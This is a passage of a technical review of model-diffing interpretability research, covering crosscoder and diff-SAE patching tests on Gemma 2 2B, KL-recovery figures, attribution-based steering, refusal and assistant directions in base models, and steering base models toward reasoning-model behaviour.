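The test measures how much the chosen latents matter. Minder and colleagues introduce it by asking whether one could transform the base model into the chat model with little compute, but the procedure can't do this because it uses the chat model twice. The encoder computes the strengths from the chat activation, and the chat model's later layers make the prediction.

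### The baseline

With no latents added, the prediction comes from a hybrid model, made of the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's layers after it. The recovery figures all use this hybrid as their baseline. The base model's own output is considerably further from the chat model's:

| What makes the prediction | KL, full response | KL, tokens 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model throughout | 0.482 | 1.69 |
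| Base activations, then chat layers | 0.282 | 1.047 |
| The same, with all crosscoder latents added | about 0.12 | about 0.23 |

The last row follows from the recoveries that Minder and colleagues report, 59% over full responses and 78% over tokens 2 to 10.

Switching to the chat model's later layers, with no latents added, lowers the KL by 41% on full responses and 38% on the early tokens. If recovery were measured from the base model's own output, the hybrid with all latents would recover 76% and 86%. Those figures would include the reduction from the chat layers, which is a good reason to use the lower baseline, measured after the switch. However, the chat layers were not trained on base activations, so some of the baseline KL may come from this mismatch rather than from missing chat features.

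### The patching equation

For a set of latents S, the April 2025 version of the paper defines the modified activation as

h_S = h(base) + Σ fⱼ ( dⱼ(chat) − dⱼ(base) ), summed over the latents in S

Each latent in S has its base contribution removed and its chat contribution put in. The paper went through more than one version before Minder and colleagues published it at the NeurIPS conference, and in one of them the sum contains only fⱼ dⱼ(chat). The two equations can give very different activations, and only the one with the subtraction fits the formula that the researchers state for the case where S contains every latent:

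h_all = ĥ(chat) + ε(base)

To check this, recall that each reconstruction is the sum of the latents' contributions plus a constant c, and that the base activation is its reconstruction plus its error, ĥ(base) + ε(base). Substituting these gives

- chat minus base directions: h_all = ĥ(chat) + ε(base) − ( c(chat) − c(base) )
- chat directions only: h_all = ĥ(chat) + ε(base) + ( ĥ(base) − c(chat) )

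With the base reconstruction subtracted, the result differs from the stated formula only by a vector that is constant across tokens. Without the subtraction, the chat reconstruction is added on top of the base reconstruction, so the activation contains two copies of everything the models share. Dumas and colleagues later repeated the experiment and give their formula as the base activation plus ĥ(chat) − ĥ(base), which includes the constants and exactly equals ĥ(chat) + ε(base).

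A small example shows the size of the problem. Suppose a shared latent has strength 3 and direction (1, 0) in both models, while a chat-only latent has strength 2, chat direction (0, 1) and a base direction of zero. The constants are zero, the base activation is (3, 0.5) and the chat activation is (3, 2.5). Patching in both latents gives

- with the subtraction: (3, 0.5) + (0, 0) + (0, 2) = (3, 2.5)
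- without it: (3, 0.5) + (3, 0) + (0, 2) = (6, 2.5)

The equation with the subtraction reproduces the chat activation, and the one without it doubles the shared concept. If S contains only the chat-only latent, both equations give (3, 2.5).

This is why the choice hardly matters for chat-only latents, whose base directions are close to zero, as Minder and colleagues note in a footnote to the April version. It would matter a great deal for the full dictionary, since 62,373 of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 73,728 latents are shared. It could also matter for the ranked sets discussed below. Minder and colleagues compare 3,176 latents from each crosscoder, but only 134 of the BatchTopK ones are chat-only, and the rest have longer base directions to subtract.

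### The latents and the error

The difference between the two activations splits exactly into a part that the crosscoder reconstructs and a part that it misses:

h(chat) − h(base) = ( ĥ(chat) − ĥ(base) ) + ( ε(chat) − ε(base) )

The all-latents intervention adds the reconstructed part to the base activation. Minder and colleagues also tried adding only the part the crosscoder missed, which gives ĥ(base) + ε(chat). If the crosscoder had captured everything that affects the output, this should not have narrowed the gap between the models' predictions.

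| Added to the base activation | Full response | Tokens 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All latents, either crosscoder | 59% | 78% |
| Error, L1 crosscoder | slightly more than 59% | 52% |
| Error, BatchTopK crosscoder | slightly more than 59% | 45% |

On full responses, adding the error reduces the KL slightly more than adding all the latents together, but on the early tokens it leaves more than twice as much KL as the latents do. The recoveries from the two parts add up to more than 100%, so they are not shares of a whole. Minder and colleagues conclude that crosscoders are good at capturing the early behaviour that frames a response but poor at capturing what comes later.

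The early tokens affect the full-response figure less than their high KL might suggest. If a response had 200 scored tokens, the nine early ones would supply about 17% of the baseline total, and a recovery of 78% there and 59% overall would imply about 55% on the rest. So the latents still account for a good part of the difference later in the response. The drop would make sense if the differences at the start are large and of a few recurring kinds, such as refusing or introducing a list, while later ones are smaller and more varied. A dictionary with a limited number of active latents would learn the recurring kinds more easily.

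The BatchTopK crosscoder explains about 88% of the variance in each model's activations, but its error still matters a lot because the unexplained variance can be large compared with the difference between the models. Suppose the activations have an average squared length of 100, the difference between them has a squared length of 20, and the crosscoder's error in each model has a squared length of 12. If the two errors were unrelated, the difference between them would have a squared length of 24, more than the whole difference between the models. In practice the errors are probably similar, because the models are, and much of them will cancel. Even so, a crosscoder can reconstruct two activations well but their difference poorly.

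The two crosscoders recover almost exactly the same amount with all their latents, even though the L1 one splits many shared concepts into a chat-only and a base-only latent. The equation shows how this can happen. If both latents in such a pair have strength f and direction d, the chat-only latent adds fd to the base activation and the base-only latent subtracts fd, leaving the activation unchanged. The mistake therefore cancels out when the researchers patch in all the latents, and would show up only when they patch in some of them.

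### Whether the most chat-specific latents matter most

To test this, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 latents with the highest norm difference Δ from the BatchTopK crosscoder. They split each set into a top half and a bottom half by Δ, and patched in one half at a time. Each half contains 1,588 latents, about 2% of the dictionary. They give most of the results as KL values, which correspond to these recoveries:

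| Crosscoder | Half, ranked by Δ | Full response | Tokens 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Top | 18% | 50% |
| BatchTopK | Bottom | 5% | 6% |
| L1 | Top | 15% | 29% |
| L1 | Bottom | 14% | 41% |

For BatchTopK, the ranking works well. On the early tokens, the top half recovers 50%, nearly two thirds of what the whole dictionary recovers. But over full responses it recovers 18%, less than a third of the whole dictionary's 59%. So most of what the dictionary recovers later in the response must involve other latents, including the shared ones.

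Shared latents can help close the gap because a latent counts as shared if its base and chat directions are about equally long, even if they point in different directions. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only 61% of shared latents have directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. When two directions have equal length and a similarity of exactly 0.9, patching adds a vector 45% as long as either. Activations are also generally larger in the chat model, so patching in a shared latent often strengthens a concept that the base model already has. Many such changes to existing concepts may affect the output more than a few new concepts do.

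For the L1 crosscoder, Δ gives no useful ranking. The top and bottom halves do equally well over full responses, and the bottom half does better on the early tokens. This fits the earlier finding that some latents with very low error ratios rank near the bottom by Δ. When Minder and colleagues instead ranked the latents by latent scaling, combining each latent's rank on the error and reconstruction ratios, the top half did nearly as well on the early tokens as the top half for BatchTopK.

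Decoupling could explain why some of the L1 latents are of little use on their own. Suppose both models have a concept at strength 3, and the crosscoder has given each model its own latent for it. Patching in the chat-only latent without its base-only counterpart raises the concept to strength 6 in the base activation, twice its strength in the chat model, which makes the activation less like the chat model's. The early-token results fit this account, although Minder and colleagues did not test it directly.

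Comparing the two crosscoders is complicated because Δ also affects how much each latent adds. By the definition of Δ, the base direction is 2(1 − Δ) times as long as the chat direction when the chat direction is the longer one. If both point the same way, a latent with Δ = 0.9 adds a vector 80% as long as its chat contribution, and one with Δ = 0.7 adds only 40%. The BatchTopK set extends some way below 0.9, so its top half makes larger changes than its bottom half for the same latent strengths. In the L1 set every latent is above 0.9, so their Δ values differ little. This may explain part of the contrast between 50% and 6%.

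However, neither the size of the change nor the number of tokens on which the latents are active can explain the latent-scaling result for the L1 crosscoder. The ranking reorders a set in which every latent adds at least 80% of its chat contribution. Latents with low error ratios also tend to be active less often (the rank correlation between error ratio and frequency is 0.83), yet the half with the lower ratios recovers more of the gap. This is the strongest evidence in the test that latent scaling identifies latents that matter to the output.

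### Patching only the template tokens

Many chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens. Two thirds of those in the BatchTopK crosscoder have at least a third of their activations there, and the latent that responds after a refusal has 97%. The crosscoder also has two latents for false information from the user. One has 16% of its activations on template tokens, while the other has 48% and activates more strongly there. This would make sense if the chat model detects the error while processing the message and then carries that information forward to the template tokens.

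Minder and colleagues tested the importance of these positions without using a dictionary. They kept the base activation everywhere except at the template tokens, where they used the full chat activation:

- at a template token: h = h(chat)
- at any other token: h = h(base)

The template result was a KL of 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over tokens 2 to 10, or recoveries of 15% and 52%. The paper describes this as equal to or slightly better than patching in the more chat-specific half of the latents. That holds on the early tokens, but over full responses the top BatchTopK half does slightly better, with a KL of 0.230.

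The scores exclude the first response token because the model predicts it from the last template position, where the intervention supplies the exact chat activation. At later positions, the layer-13 activation comes from the base model, and the chat activations at the template tokens can influence the prediction only through attention in later layers.

About half of the early recovery available at layer 13 comes from a handful of positions, which fits the idea that the chat model stores the results of processing the request there. The much smaller recovery over full responses suggests that this stored information matters less as the answer goes on, or that differences at the response tokens themselves matter more.

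Another explanation is that the base model is unfamiliar with template tokens. If its activations there are abnormal, replacing them with chat activations would help even if those contained nothing about the request. This problem occurs in other model families, such as Llama, where Minder and colleagues found that some template tokens had very different embeddings (the vectors with which tokens enter the model). For the Llama crosscoders, they replaced those tokens with ordinary text such as line breaks and number signs. One could distinguish the explanations by taking the chat activations at the template tokens from a different conversation. If the recovery stayed at about 50%, the tokens would mostly be supplying a general signal that a response should begin. If it fell sharply, they would be supplying information about the particular request.

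The template tokens also don't account for the whole gap at either stage. Even on the early tokens, nearly half of the baseline KL remains after the intervention, so the chat model must also do some of the relevant computation at the user's words or at the response tokens.

### Diff-SAEs recover more

Dumas and colleagues ran the same kind of test with a diff-SAE, the autoencoder trained directly on h(chat) − h(base), and compared it with the crosscoder and an ordinary autoencoder trained on the chat model. They tried patching in everything, only the latents with a latent-scaling ratio ν below 0.6, and only those with ν below 0.3. A lower ν means that a latent is more specific to the chat model.

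| Dictionary | Whole reconstruction | Error | Only latents with ν below 0.3 or 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% | roughly 10% to 20% |
| Chat-model autoencoder | not given | not given | roughly 10% to 20% |
| Diff-SAE | 88% | 30% | over 40% to 60% |

The crosscoder figures agree with the earlier full-response results, so the diff-SAE figures probably also describe full responses. If so, the KL remaining after patching in the reconstruction is 12% of the baseline for the diff-SAE and 40% for the crosscoder. The diff-SAE's error is also less important than the crosscoder's, but it still recovers 30%, so the diff-SAE hasn't captured everything that matters.

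Higher recovery is expected because the diff-SAE is trained to rebuild the difference itself, which a crosscoder represents only as a by-product. If the diff-SAE rebuilt the difference perfectly, adding its output to the base activation would give the chat activation, and recovery would necessarily be 100%. The 88% therefore measures how well the dictionary compresses a difference the researchers already have. It doesn't by itself show that the latents correspond to separate concepts.

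The diff-SAE's advantage with selected latents could have had a simple cause, since far more of its latents fall below each threshold than of the crosscoder's. Dumas and colleagues checked this by training a much smaller diff-SAE, with 2,304 latents in total, as many as there are numbers in the activation. As before, about 100 were active at a time. It explained 76% of the variance in the difference, compared with 82% for the larger one, and recovered

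- 37% of the KL with latents below ν = 0.3
- 55% with latents below ν = 0.6
- 82% with all latents

These are only slightly below the results for the larger dictionary. The small diff-SAE has fewer latents in total than either set of 3,176 in the crosscoder ranking test, yet it recovers more than all 73,728 crosscoder latents together, so dictionary size isn't the main reason for the diff-SAE's advantage.

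Even with this control, the diff-SAE has more latents available to describe what chat training changed. Both dictionaries use about 100 latents per token, but all of the diff-SAE's describe the difference between the models. Most of the crosscoder's have to describe the text itself, such as its subject and grammar, which both models represent in much the same way, so only a few are left for the difference. Reducing the diff-SAE's active latents to that number would show how much of its advantage comes from having more of them for this purpose. The extra latents are useful to someone looking for changes, and subtracting the activations is what frees them. But because of them, the comparison doesn't show that the diff-SAE's individual latents are better.

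### Other text, other models and further controls

The main results come from responses that Gemma wrote. Minder and colleagues repeated the test for the L1 crosscoder on about 700,000 tokens from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations with responses from other models. The results followed the same pattern, so it is unlikely to depend on Gemma's phrasing, and the confidence intervals were narrower because there was more text. The repeat test isn't fully independent, because LMSYS-Chat also supplied the chat half of the crosscoder's training data. It also doesn't cover the BatchTopK crosscoder, for which the ranking by Δ works.

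A simple control would be to add the same vector, the average difference between the chat and base activations, at every token. If chat training shifts all activations in one direction, this would recover some of the KL without any latents. This matters for the reported figures because the formula for all latents includes the constant c(chat) − c(base), and the diff-SAE's reconstruction also includes a constant. Subtracting the KL recovered by these constants alone would show how much of the recovery depends on latents responding to the text. It would also make the results for selected latents easier to compare with those for the full reconstruction, since the equation for selected latents omits the constant.

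In the ranking test, the bottom half by Δ controls for the number of latents, but not for how often they are active or the length of the vectors they add. In both crosscoders, model-specific latents are often active more frequently than shared ones. A random set of latents matched on frequency and vector length would show whether the top BatchTopK half recovers 50% of the early KL because its latents are specific to the chat model or because they change the activation more.

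The recovery percentages come from one layer of one model with 2 billion parameters, and there is little evidence from larger models. Minder and colleagues' results for Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B show which latents are specific to the chat model, but not how much KL they recover. In a larger model, more of the chat behaviour might develop before or after the middle layer, and a dictionary of the same size would cover a smaller share of the model's concepts.

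Kassem and colleagues tested some larger models, but they judged latents by steering, not KL recovery. On their ten narrowly fine-tuned models, a BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents succeeded on five and one with 400 succeeded on four, so more active latents did not help. These failures could occur even with high KL recovery. A behaviour that appears in one conversation in a thousand, with ten times the average KL there, accounts for about 1% of the total KL, so a dictionary could miss it entirely and still recover 99%.

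## Steering the base model itself

In the patching tests, the chat model's later layers read the added latents and made the prediction. A stricter test adds a vector to the base model's activation and leaves the rest of the computation to the base model:

- patching into the chat model: base layers up to layer 13, add latents, chat layers after it
- steering the base model: base layers up to layer 13, add αv, base layers after it

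Steering can fail even if the vector is exactly right, because chat training may also have changed how the later layers process it. These layers matter in Gemma 2 2B: Minder and colleagues narrowed the gap by switching to the chat model's later layers, before adding any latents. If steering works, the base model's later layers must already be able to turn the added direction into chat-like text.

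### Finding the latent behind one token

Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, trained a diff-SAE with about 18,000 latents on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. Many latents are active at any one token, so they needed a way to find the one most responsible for a particular difference in prediction:

1. Choose a position where the KL between the base and chat predictions is high.
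2. For each latent's direction v, compute how fast the KL changes as one begins to add v to the base activation.
3. Take the direction with the most negative rate and steer the base model with it.

They call the rate in step 2 the latent's attribution:

attribution(v) = d/dλ KL( base with h + λv ‖ chat ), at λ = 0

By the chain rule, this equals g · v, where g is the gradient of the KL with respect to the activation h. Researchers can compute g once and take its dot product with every direction in the dictionary, which takes far less compute than running the model 18,000 times.

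In their example, the chat model refuses an inappropriate request. At one position it writes "you", while the base model gives a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. To check that this token matters, they let the base model continue from each version. It translated the phrase in the user's request in 92% of continuations after the quotation mark, compared with 71% after "you". Steering with the top-ranked latent raised the base model's probability for "you" to 0.9 and halved the KL at that position.

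Half of the KL can remain even after steering makes the right token the most likely one. For instance, if the chat model gave "you" a probability of 0.5 and the steered model gave it 0.9, the KL would still be at least 0.37 nats.

This shows directly that the base model's later layers can turn a chat latent into the chat model's next word. But this was only one token, and most base continuations still complied with the request once "you" was in place. Aranguri and colleagues did the work in a two-week sprint and describe their findings as preliminary.

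### Why the slope at zero can mislead

The attribution describes an infinitesimally small push, but steering usually needs a large one. Take the cheese example again, where the base model's probabilities for "To", "I" and "My" are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and the chat model's are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Suppose that each unit of latent A raises the logit of "To" by 1. Latent B does the same, but also raises the logit of "My" by 2. The KL from the chat model is then:

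| | Slope at zero | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | −1.12 | 1.57 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Latent B | −1.15 | 1.57 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.70 |

Ranking by slope puts B slightly ahead of A. But at strength 4, A has almost closed the gap, while B has raised the KL above its starting value because "My" now has a probability of 52%. This side effect had little influence on the slope because "My" started at 1%. The slope is a poor forecast even for A, since extending it in a straight line would give a negative KL beyond a strength of about 1.4, which is impossible.

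Real models are less predictable than this example because their later layers don't respond in proportion to the size of a push. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2026 experiment that steered a base robot-control model along the average shift that reinforcement learning had produced. On one set of tasks, the model's success rate rose from 82.8% to 88.2% at strength 0.5, then fell to 73.2% at strength 2. On another set, strength 0.5 made almost no difference and strength 2 worked best, raising success from 95.4% to 98.8%. The slope at zero strength would have been a poor predictor of either result.

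The attribution formula also leaves out how active a latent is in the context. A direction can have a steep slope even if the chat model's activation hardly differs from the base model's along it. Such a direction would be good for steering but would explain little of what chat training changed at that token. Multiplying the slope by the latent's strength would make the attribution a better measure of that change.

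### KL dashboards

To interpret a latent, Aranguri and colleagues look at the predictions it helps to change as well as the texts on which it is active. For a given latent, they collect high-KL positions where its attribution is among the three most negative. At each position they list the tokens with the highest values of two quantities:

- raised by chat training: p(chat) · log( p(chat) / p(base) )
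- lowered by chat training: p(base) · log( p(base) / p(chat) )

These are the individual terms of the KL divergence in its two directions. In the cheese example, "To" would top the first list with 0.66 and "I" would top the second with 1.91. The token that chat training raised most isn't always the chat model's top choice. At one position in their data, the top choice was "me", but an exclamation mark had the largest increase by this measure.

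One latent's dashboard showed "concerns" as the most reduced token in three contexts, which suggested that the latent suppresses a phrase rather than adding behaviour. To test this, Aranguri and colleagues used a greeting in which the assistant offers help "with any questions". Without steering, 42% of 1,000 continuations added "or concerns". Steering with the latent reduced this to 2%, and 40% continued with "you have" instead.

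They ran this test on a hybrid model with base layers through layer 13 and chat layers after it. The test confirms the latent's effect on the chat model's later layers, but doesn't show that the base model's own layers would respond the same way. They also added up attributions over whole chat responses and found a latent for roleplay and another for expressing uncertainty. Steering with the uncertainty latent made a model sound unsure about questions with definite answers. They used the roleplay latent to steer the chat model, so the example with "you" is still their clearest test of the base model itself.

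### Refusal directions in base models

Steering vectors computed by subtracting one average activation from another also provide evidence about whole responses. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found such a vector for refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

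Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, asked whether the same direction works in base models. They computed it from 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, once with the base model's activations and once with the chat model's, then tried both versions on the base model. They used two interventions:

- add the direction: h̃ = h + αr, at one layer
- remove the direction: h̃ = h − (h · r̂) r̂, at every layer

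Here r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. They tested Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B (with Vicuna as its chat version) on 100 harmful requests and counted the responses that began with phrases like "I cannot".

Without steering, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for the chat models. Both refused about 3% of harmless ones. Adding either version of the refusal direction raised the base models' refusals of harmful requests to over 88%, but also made them refuse harmless requests. The chat model's direction therefore worked well for inducing refusals in the base models.

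Removing the refusal direction had less uniform effects. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the direction found in either the base or the chat model almost eliminated the base model's refusals, so these base models seem to rely on much the same direction as their chat versions. In LLaMA 1, removing it had little effect, so adding the direction can evidently make this model refuse even though its existing refusals don't depend on it. In Vicuna, removing the chat model's direction suppressed refusals, but removing the base model's direction did not. Steering LLaMA 1 with the base model's direction often led to what Kissane and colleagues call incompetent refusals, in which the model says it doesn't understand or isn't able to help.

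The difference may come from the date of the training data, since LLaMA 1's web text predates ChatGPT's release, whereas Qwen and Gemma could have learned assistant-style refusals from chatbot output in pretraining. But LLaMA 1 is also an older and weaker model, which might be enough to explain the difference. In a follow-up check, Kissane and colleagues found that Pythia 12B, an open model trained on the Pile, refused 13% of harmful requests with a plain prompt. With Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though many of those refusals were again incompetent. Scoring by opening phrases makes such refusals hard to separate from deliberate ones.

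Representing refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies several distinct refusal directions, and steering along four of them produced refusals in different styles. A base model that refuses when researchers add one direction has reproduced one kind of chat refusal, but it may still differ from the chat model in when it refuses and how it explains its refusals.

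### The Assistant Axis in base models

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested a direction for the assistant character as a whole, which is broader than refusal. They prompted chat models to play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged the activations over the responses for each role. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when it behaves normally, minus the average over the roles it fully played.

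Lu and colleagues extracted the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions. Base models don't reliably take turns in a conversation, so the researchers had them complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They generated 400 completions per opening at each steering strength, and a Claude model sorted the completions into categories.

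Steering towards the assistant made both base models describe supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, more often and religious or spiritual purposes less often. Both also mentioned agreeable traits, such as being friendly or kind, more often. Gemma's completions became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's mentioned creativity and curiosity less.

The steered models mostly wrote as helpful people rather than as AIs. Lu and colleagues concluded from this that the axis largely draws on human characters from pretraining and that post-training adds the association with being an AI. The openings may have favoured this result, since "My job is to" is something a person would normally write. A context that mentioned a chatbot might have brought out the AI identity even in the base model.

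Lu and colleagues also fed the Gemma chat model's role-play responses to its base version and found almost the same main directions of variation among the roles. This suggests that the base model distinguishes the roles in a similar way. However, both models processed the same text, in which the roles were already easy to tell apart, so the result shows that the base model can recognise the roles but not whether it can adopt them unprompted.

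### Steering towards a reasoning model

A single vector applied at every token can't reproduce behaviour that has to change from one step to the next. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues therefore built a system that chooses among several vectors as the base model writes (*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, 2026). They tried to reproduce the behaviour of reasoning models, which write long solutions before answering, so their results don't directly measure the gap between a base model and an ordinary chat model.

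They first needed a list of the things a reasoning model does. They collected its responses to 12,102 exam questions, averaged the activations within each of about 430,000 sentences, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. They selected dictionaries with only 5 to 15 latents, so each latent has to cover a broad type of sentence. At most three latents are active per sentence. Another language model named the types from examples, giving categories such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Numeric Calculation Steps".

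The categories seem reasonably meaningful. A person who labelled the 15 latents for one model without seeing the machine's labels agreed fully on eight and partly on six. Retraining that model's dictionary with different random seeds gave similar latents, with 93% matching at a cosine similarity above 0.7. But Venhoff and colleagues report elsewhere that the latents within their dictionaries tend to point in almost the same direction. If that holds for this dictionary too, two latents could have a similarity above 0.7 without representing the same category.

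Next they trained one steering vector per category in the base model. They fed the base model the reasoning model's solutions and found the positions where its top token differed from the token in the text. At each such position, the dictionary assigned a category c from the reasoning model's activation. They then trained the vector for that category, along with a small network α that sets its strength, to make the base model predict the reasoning model's token:

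- steered activation: h̃ = h + α(h, c) v_c
- loss: −log p( reasoning model's token | steered base model )

The researchers placed the vectors about 37% of the way through the layers and left the base model's weights unchanged. They trained the vectors on 9,794 questions covering mathematics, science and general reasoning. For each pair of models, they trained three sets of vectors and kept the set that worked best on separate questions.

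The resulting hybrid model writes a solution as follows:

1. Both models read the text so far and predict the next token.
2. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they disagree, the dictionary reads the reasoning model's activation and picks the most active category.
4. The hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activation, and the base model writes the token.

Steering requires more of the base model than swapping tokens does. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model supplied about 8% of the tokens, which was enough for a 0.6-billion-parameter base model to recover most of its reasoning ability. In Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid, the reasoning model supplies only a category, and the base model has to choose the token itself.

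### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Venhoff and colleagues measured the recovery of accuracy, which is a different quantity from KL recovery:

accuracy recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

The experiments covered nine pairs of base and reasoning models, tested on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH500) and 1,000 further competition problems. Four of the reasoning models, from the Open-Reasoner-Zero project, were trained with reinforcement learning. Four others were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, by supervised fine-tuning on its solutions. The ninth, QwQ-32B, was trained with supervised learning on worked reasoning and then with reinforcement learning.

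| Reasoning models | Training | Accuracy recovery | Tokens steered, GSM8K | Tokens steered, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 0.5B to 32B | Reinforcement learning | about 76% on average | 7% to 12% | 5% to 12% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B and 8B | Distillation | almost none | 16% to 18% | 12% to 13% |
| R1-Distill 14B and 32B | Distillation | about 15% to 20% | 15% to 23% | 13% to 23% |
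| QwQ-32B | Both | about 20% | 29% | 23% |

The average for the four distilled models was 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills its base version already has, while distillation teaches new ones. They reason that the steering vectors must work for one group of models and fail for the other, because the two groups had similar accuracy and their dictionaries scored about equally well. The vectors for the reinforcement-learning models also reached a much lower training loss.

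In one example, the task is to find the largest possible |a| + |b| + |c| for a quadratic ax² + bx + c that stays between −1 and 1 for x from 0 to 1. The base model gets it wrong. The hybrid, steered at about 12% of tokens, first arrives at 1, writes that this seems too low, then tries a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1 and gets the correct answer, 17. It doesn't prove that no larger value exists.

The contrast fits Meng and colleagues' comparison of predictions, in which reinforcement learning mostly promoted tokens that the base model already ranked highly, while supervised fine-tuning made broader changes. A small change should be enough to move a token from second place to first. This may also explain some of the difference in training loss, since training the vectors for the reinforcement-learning models would start from better predictions.

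It is harder to conclude that distillation teaches new skills. Meng and colleagues' token swaps showed that accuracy can collapse after a few bad tokens. If steering picked a wrong token at one in five steered positions, a 1,000-token solution with 6% of its tokens steered would contain 12 errors, and a 4,000-token solution with 23% steered would contain 184. If distilled models write longer solutions, the hybrid could fail on them even when most of the vectors work. The 2,048-token cap on training solutions would also have cut more from longer ones, leaving the vectors with few examples of late steps such as checking an answer.

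The elimination argument is also incomplete, because two dictionaries can score equally well but differ in how useful they are during generation. For R1-Distill 14B, two categories, problem restatement and metacognitive markers, accounted for 99% of the steered positions on MATH500. A hybrid that mostly applies one of two vectors can't adapt much to different steps. By contrast, the three most common categories for Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B covered only 69% of its steered positions.

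All four reinforcement-learning pairs use Qwen2.5 base models, which may have seen many worked answers in pretraining. The comparison at 32 billion parameters is the best controlled because its three reasoning models share a base model, and the reinforcement-learning pair still clearly did better. At 1.5 billion parameters, by contrast, the distilled model started from a mathematics version of Qwen2.5 and the reinforcement-learning model from the general version.

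The prompts may have inflated the gap that steering had to close. Venhoff and colleagues told the reasoning models to reason step by step but gave the base and hybrid models only the question, so that any reasoning in the hybrid would come from the vectors. Some of the recovery could come from the vectors having the same effect as that instruction. Testing the base model with the instruction would show how much of the recovery this explains.

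### Where the timing comes from

Reinforcement learning may teach a model when to use its skills, but the hybrid doesn't test whether the base model could learn that timing on its own, because the reasoning model still runs in full at every position. The reasoning model's prediction determines whether to steer, and its activation determines which vector to use. The base model's activation determines only the steering strength.

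The gate turns steering on when the models disagree, so it also supplies the information that the base model's first choice differs from the reasoning model's. Suppose the base model gives "So" a probability of 0.50 and "But" 0.45, and the reasoning model would write "But". Almost any vector that makes "So" less likely will then produce the right token, whatever skill the vector is meant to represent. A simple control would be to use the base model's second choice at every disagreement, without a vector. If that recovered much of the accuracy, the gate would be more responsible for the result than the categories.

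Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few vectors, applied so sparsely, can't store the answers. This is true of the vectors, but the reasoning model also supplies information during generation when it chooses a category at each steered position. Each choice among 15 categories can carry up to log₂ 15, or 3.9 bits. In a 500-token solution with 60 steered positions, the choices could carry up to 234 bits, while specifying a whole number below 1,000 takes about 10. The reasoning model's guidance could matter even if it doesn't encode the answer. The model may already have identified which approach will succeed, and the sequence of categories can lead the base model through it.

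An earlier version of the paper contains an experiment that separates some of these contributions. It used Qwen2.5-32B as the base model and QwQ-32B as the reasoning model, and added a general bias vector that was the same for all categories. On MATH500 the results were:

| Model or intervention | Accuracy | Accuracy recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% | 0% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
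| Bias with random vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| Bias with trained vectors, category chosen at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4% | 100% |

Choosing the right category added 6.6 percentage points over choosing one at random, which is good evidence that the categories carry useful information. But the bias vector alone accounted for well over half of the recovery. The three reduced versions differ by only one point, or five problems out of 500, so their order means little. The random-category test changes which vector the hybrid applies but not the positions it steers, so it is better evidence about choosing the right skill than about using it at the right moment.

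That version relied even more on the reasoning model. At each position, the hybrid tried several steering strengths and several spans of earlier tokens, then kept whichever resulting token the reasoning model gave the highest probability. This selection could have made even random vectors useful, because it would have discarded most of the bad tokens they produced. The published version replaces the selection with the trained network that sets the strength from the base model's activation.

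Between the two versions, recovery fell from 91% on MATH500 to about 20% across the three benchmarks for QwQ-32B, and from 57% or 58% to between 15% and 20% for the two larger distilled models. The method, prompts and benchmarks all changed, so the drop has no single clear cause. Some of the earlier figures were also imprecise. The same base model scored 59.4% in one comparison and 63.4% in another, a difference large enough to lower the recovery for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model from 57% to 50%.

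The interpretation also changed between versions. The earlier version suggested that distillation, like reinforcement learning, might mainly teach models when to use existing strategies. A conference abstract for *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* then reported a sharp contrast between five reinforcement-learning models and four distilled ones. The published version has four of each and puts QwQ-32B in its own group. The experiment with random categories used QwQ-32B, so it provides little evidence about the four models that now support the main claim.

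A more direct test would replace the reasoning model with a small classifier, trained on the base model's activations to decide when to steer and with which vector. If this hybrid performed as well as the one with the reasoning model, the timing would be simple enough to add to the base model separately. If it failed, deciding what to do next might be a large part of the reasoning ability, even though the base model could already perform the individual steps.

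Finished solutions also provide some evidence against the idea that reasoning models learn good timing. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label behaviours in 15,282 responses from reasoning models and ordinary instruction-tuned models. Reasoning models expressed uncertainty in 25% to 85% of responses, compared with 4% to 28% for instruction-tuned models, but responses that expressed uncertainty were no more likely to be correct. Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning was among the behaviours most closely tied to correct answers, and reasoning models showed it no more often than instruction-tuned models. The link between matched confidence and correctness may be partly circular, because GPT-4o had the correct answer when it judged whether the confidence was justified.

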